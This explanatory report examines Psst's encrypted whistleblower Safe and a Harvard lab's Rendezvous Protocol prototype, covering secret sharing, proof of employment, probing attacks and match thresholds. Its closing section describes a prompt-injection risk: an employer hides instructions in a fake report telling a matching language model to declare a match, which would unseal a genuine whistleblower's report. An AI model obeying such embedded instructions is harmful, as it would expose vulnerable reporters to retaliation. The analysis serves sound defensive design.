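TIME's last criticism was that privilege protects depositors only from people who respect legal norms. A government that ignored those norms could seize a lawyer's computer or pressure staff to open deposits. Encryption would still protect a copy of the database if the government did not get the private key. With the key, officials could read the stored deposits, but depositors who had left out their names and used Tor would be the hardest to identify.

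Gibson accepted the limitations TIME raised but argued that the status quo is riskier, because public accountability now depends on a shrinking number of people willing to wreck their careers. This is a strong reason to build something like the Safe, even an imperfect one, but it doesn't show that the Safe is the safest choice for a particular depositor, who could also contact a lawyer through Signal. For someone who already wants advice, Signal avoids the risk of altered website code. The Safe has more to offer someone who would otherwise stay silent, because it can match their report with a colleague's, which a lawyer contacted through Signal would not normally do.

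### Secrecy does not prevent retaliation

Encryption and privilege can stop an employer from learning about a deposit. If Ruth's employer finds out some other way, she needs employment law to protect her job. Secrecy can make a retaliation claim harder to prove, because an employee usually has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she had reported something. The deposit might also not count as a protected report, since many whistleblower laws cover reports to an employer or a public authority, and Psst is neither.

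Employees who raise concerns openly can also struggle to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Senators introduced it in May 2025 and proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In October, the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass the Act.

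## Prototypes for automatic matching and proof of employment

Psst wants to match deposits without anyone reading them first. A lawyer now has to open two deposits to find out whether they match. When the Safe launched, Gibson told TIME that she wanted to remove herself from the process, so that "even I don't see it unless there's a match".

### From a language model to a Harvard prototype

Psst originally planned for the second version of the Safe to use a large language model on a closed network to find patterns among deposits, according to its funding proposal on Manifund. It was also working with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society on a way to verify depositors and reduce spam. Psst missed its planned date of early 2025 for the second version. In August 2025, Jones reported that Psst was developing a matching algorithm and working on an updated Safe with a university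 technology lab.

Berkman Klein's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst for four months in 2025. According to the lab's *News* page, it built prototypes for proving employment and a storage system that keeps reports sealed until similar ones arrive. The team had planned to present the work at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Lusaka, in 2026, and hoped to get feedback there on risks and usability. When the conference did not take place, the team published its write-ups and code online and invited readers to send questions and ideas instead, as the Applied Social Media Lab (2026) explained that May.

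The matching system in these write-ups compares tags and does not use a language model.

There is no public sign that Psst has put any of the lab's tools into use, though the write-ups can give the impression that the system is already running. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Nora Trapp, an engineer at the lab, presents the system's workflow as the Safe's own, with software that confirms a depositor is an insider, then seals the report until enough others match. But Trapp also calls the code a prototype, and Psst describes a different process. Under the Safe's terms, lawyers match deposits by hand, and Psst reserves "a closed algorithmic system" for the next version. In May 2026, Psst was still asking depositors questions so that its legal team would know whether to decrypt their deposits. In December, it still listed automatic pattern recognition as a future feature. Its descriptions of the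 Safe don't mention proof of employment.

### The Rendezvous Protocol

The lab calls its matching system the Rendezvous Protocol. It spreads each report over several servers, ideally each run by a different organisation, so that no single operator can open the report.

Suppose there are five servers. Psst sets the match threshold at two, meaning that the servers release nothing until they hold two matching reports. The quorum is three, meaning that fragments from any three servers are enough to rebuild a report. As Trapp describes the protocol, Ruth's and Tom's reports would then go through these steps:

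1. Ruth's device encrypts her report so that only Psst's private key can decrypt it.
2. The device splits the encrypted report into five fragments and sends one to each server, along with her tags and proof that she works at the company.
3. Each server compares her tags with those of the reports it already holds. It finds no match and keeps its fragment.
4. Two months later, Tom's device does the same with his report, under the same tags.
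5. Each server now holds two matching reports, so it sends its fragments of both to Psst.
6. Psst's computer rebuilds each encrypted report from three fragments and decrypts it with the private key.

Delivery requires enough matching reports to meet the match threshold and enough working servers to form a quorum. If two of the five servers break down, the other three can still deliver both reports. But if Tom never comes forward, Ruth's report stays sealed even when all five servers work.

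A higher quorum makes early release harder but increases the risk of losing reports when servers fail. With a quorum of three, an attacker has to control three servers to rebuild Ruth's report early, and the report survives the loss of any two. With a quorum of four, the attacker needs four servers, but losing two would make every report unrecoverable.

The match threshold is only a rule that the servers follow, so three dishonest operators could send Psst their fragments of Ruth's report before Tom had written his. (In Callisto's 2018 design, by contrast, the matching reports supply what is needed to unlock them.) But the operators could not read the encrypted text without Psst's key. Reading an unmatched report would therefore take both the key and fragments from three servers, whereas in the live Safe a lawyer needs only the key. An employer that obtained the key through a court would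 also need the fragments. Most of this benefit would disappear if Psst ran three of the servers itself.

### How to split a secret

Trapp writes that the protocol was "inspired by secret-sharing schemes" but does not name one. The best-known is Shamir's, which Arun and colleagues use in their escrow design. The following example illustrates Shamir's method, not the lab's code.

Let the secret be the number 7, standing for a small piece of Ruth's encrypted report. Her device picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and uses them to write a formula:

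f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The arithmetic is modulo 17, so the device divides each result by 17 and keeps only the remainder. Server 1 receives f(1), which is 12. Server 2 receives f(2), which is 21 and leaves 4. Server 3 receives f(3), which is 34 and leaves 0. Server 4 receives 0, and server 5 receives 4.

Psst can recover the secret from the first three shares:

3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 0 = 24, which leaves 7

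The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 work because they cancel the random parts of the formula. The 3x terms contribute 9 − 18 + 9 = 0, and the 2x² terms contribute 6 − 24 + 18 = 0, so only the 7 remains. Any other three servers also work, with different multipliers. For servers 3, 4 and 5, the sum is 10 × 0 − 15 × 0 + 6 × 4, which is again 24.

The shares from two servers reveal nothing about the secret. Someone who combines the shares from servers 1 and 2 still lacks the third, which could be any number from 0 to 16. Each possible value gives a different secret, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely.

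The basic method doesn't detect cheating. If server 2 sent 5 instead of 4, Psst would calculate 21, which leaves 4, and nothing in the sum would look wrong. A real system must also check each share. Trapp says the recipient can identify a server that sends a forged fragment and potentially ban it.

### What the servers could reveal

The servers have to compare tags while the reports are still sealed. Trapp says a server can file a report under a tag such as "Company Y, Fraud", but also that outsiders can't tell whether one person or many have raised an issue. If the tags are readable on each server, anyone who breaks into one server can find that out.

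Scrambling the labels with a publicly known formula would not help much. If there were 500 combinations of employer and issue, an intruder could scramble all 500 and see which results appeared on the server.

Arun and colleagues avoid this by giving each server only a share of the scrambled label. More than half of the servers must run a joint calculation to check whether two labels match. Trapp doesn't describe an equivalent step.

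Timing could also give Ruth away, particularly in a store with few deposits. An employer that saw a new report arrive the day after a tense meeting might guess who sent it. In the design by Arun and colleagues, the servers regularly file meaningless reports at random times to hide the real ones.

The lab also explored secure hardware, which could hide the tags from the people who run the servers. Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose encrypted memory even the machine's owner can't read. The matching program would run inside this area. Before sending anything, Ruth's device could request cryptographic evidence from the processor showing which program was running.

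That evidence identifies the program but does not show that it has no mistakes. Ruth would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Trapp acknowledges that some manufacturers have a history of vulnerabilities. He suggests combining hardware from several of them with the Rendezvous Protocol, so that one faulty chip would not expose everything. But if Ruth used an ordinary web page, an intruder who altered the page could remove the check before her browser ran it.

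### Three ways to prove employment

A lawyer can question a depositor who claims to work at Ruth's company. Software that releases reports automatically needs another way to check employment before it counts a report. The lab prototyped three, and Trapp recommends having several because each excludes some workers.

Large organisations often own known blocks of internet addresses. If Ruth connects from an address her employer owns, Psst's server can give her a signed token confirming that an anonymous user was recently on that network. Her connection passes through a large content-delivery service, so it looks to her employer like a visit to an ordinary website. She can use the token later without revealing when she connected.

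The token proves that she was on the company's network but not that she works there, because visitors and contractors may also use it. Small employers often have no address block that a server could recognise, and former employees may have no way to connect. The method also conflicts with Psst's current advice to leave the site when using a work network. The disguise does not protect against monitoring software on a work laptop.

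**Work email verified by another site**

LinkedIn and GitHub already confirm some users' work addresses. The lab built a browser extension that proves Ruth's account lists a verified address at her company, while hiding her name and the full address, so Psst never has to email her at work. Former employees can also use this method if they verified their address before leaving, but it doesn't work for people who never verified one.

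One prototype uses a signed email to check that Ruth works at the company. Company mail servers commonly attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages to combat spam. The lab's tool gives Ruth a random grocery list. She emails the list from her work account to her personal one, then uploads the email. The signature shows that the email came from the company's server, and the list shows that Ruth wrote it. Without the list, she could upload any message a colleague had sent her.

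To the whistleblower's employer, the email looks like an ordinary reminder. But it normally includes the sender's address, so the server that checks it may be able to identify her even if the resulting credential doesn't name her. The employer also keeps a copy, which investigators could look for if they knew how the tool worked. Former employees can't use this method once they lose their work accounts.

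Trapp reports that Psst's fieldwork found little risk of outsiders posing as insiders at large technology companies, government agencies and universities. Trapp also expects lawyers or journalists to filter out false reports, but by the time they read one, it may already have counted towards the match threshold and unsealed a genuine report.

### Could an employer test whether anyone has reported?

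Suppose a security manager at Ruth's company suspects that somebody has reported the chatbot. He files a false report about it, tags it "privacy" and asks Psst to contact him only if there is a match. If a lawyer contacts him, he knows that somebody else has come forward. If no lawyer does, he has some evidence that nobody else has.

This is a probing attack, and Arun and colleagues argue that every allegation escrow is vulnerable to it. Proof of employment would keep out spammers and curious outsiders, but the manager works at the company and can pass all three checks. He may also know enough about the fault to write a convincing report.

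The live Safe has some protection because a lawyer reads both deposits before contacting anyone. The lawyer might notice that the manager's account is vague, or that he seems more interested in other complainants than in the fault. But the lawyer can't easily question the manager first, because he asked to hear from Psst only after a match, so any message would tell him that someone else had filed a matching report.

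Psst could keep this human check if it used the Rendezvous Protocol, since its lawyers would still read the released reports before replying. But they could no longer examine a suspicious pattern of tags before opening Ruth's report. Either way, a convincing fake could harm her by making her think a colleague supports her account.

Arun and colleagues try to deter probing by making every reporter identifiable. Before filing a report, a user proves their real identity to a certifying authority, such as their employer or an independent body. The system splits the link between that identity and a later report among the servers, so that a group of fewer than half of them cannot recover it. When enough reports match, investigators receive the reports and the reporters' names.

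A name would help Psst's lawyers recognise the security manager. The deterrent is weaker if he is acting on his employer's instructions, because it depends on Arun and colleagues' assumption that a prober fears the law or bad publicity. Requiring names would also take away honest depositors' anonymity, which most of Psst's new clients want to keep. For a service that takes complaints about employers, that seems a lot to give up to deter an attack that lawyers can sometimes detect.

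Anonymous proof of employment does not by itself show that two reports came from two people. If Ruth filed an update under the same tags, the servers might count it as a match with her original report. The manager could also file several fake reports to meet a higher threshold. Trapp does not describe a safeguard against this.

*SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024) proposes a system for secret petitions, whose signatures stay encrypted until enough people have signed. Validators check each signer's identity without learning which petition the person is signing. The servers that hold the decryption key then jointly turn that identity into a code specific to the petition, and reject the signature if the code has already appeared. A similar code could let Psst reject duplicate reports without publishing anyone's name, but somebody would still have to verify each depositor's identity.

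### Who chooses the threshold?

In the Rendezvous Protocol, the recipient sets the match threshold, so Psst would decide how many reports are enough. Arun and colleagues let each reporter choose a threshold, and their system releases a group of reports only when it is large enough to meet the threshold of everyone in it.

Suppose three employees file matching reports and ask for groups of at least two, three and five. The system releases nothing, because only the person who asked for two would accept a pair, and a group of all three is still too small for the person who asked for five. If a fourth employee then files a matching report and asks for a group of at least three, the system releases the reports with thresholds of two, three and three. The report with a threshold of five stays sealed.

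This choice would suit a store whose depositors face different risks. An engineer with savings might accept one fellow depositor, while a colleague whose visa depends on the job might want ten. Breuer suggests a simpler arrangement in which organisers open identical petitions with thresholds of, say, 10, 50 and 100, and people sign every version they can accept.

Personal thresholds make probing easier unless the system limits which reports it compares. The security manager could file a false report that requires 5,000 matches, so that the system would never release it, then break into one server to see whether it had matched anything. Arun and colleagues prevent this by comparing reports only when they need the same number of further matches. The manager can then find Ruth's report only by risking the release of his own alongside it.

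Cautious choices also make matches rarer. If five employees each had a 40 per cent chance of reporting a shared concern, requiring three reports instead of two would cut the chance of a match from about 66 per cent to about 32 per cent. Psst has received few deposits, so it has good reason to keep the threshold at two.

### What tags miss

The Applied Social Media Lab defines matching reports as those with the same company tag and the same issue tag. This test can miss two people who have raised a similar concern. If Ruth and Tom had chosen different issue tags, the servers would never connect their reports, but a lawyer looking through the tags might notice that both came from the same small department and investigate.

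The protocol would also release unrelated complaints that share both tags, so like manual matching, it can't guarantee that a report stays sealed until somebody raises a similar concern.

Arun and colleagues defend exact matching because it is simple and robust, and because a false match can expose a report too early. Reports in their system use fixed categories, which can be as specific as fraud above a certain amount.

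A language model could compare the accounts themselves and might identify that Ruth's test should have caught Tom's fault, but it would need readable text. A "closed" model keeps that text from an outside AI company, but not necessarily from whoever runs the server. Psst could run the model inside secure hardware, though depositors would then depend on the chip's protections. Alternatively, a small model on Ruth's device could suggest tags before the device encrypts her report. This would keep her readable account off the server, but reports would still be matched by exact tags.

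If a model decided when to release reports, the security manager would also have a new way to probe the safe. He could write an account that touched on many possible problems, or hide instructions in it telling the model to declare a match. A lawyer might spot the trick, but only after the model had unsealed somebody else's report.

Psst would need to measure how often a model missed real matches and flagged false ones. The 55 submissions that GIJN reported are far too few for that. Psst could test a model on invented reports, but these might be easier to match than the partial accounts real employees write.
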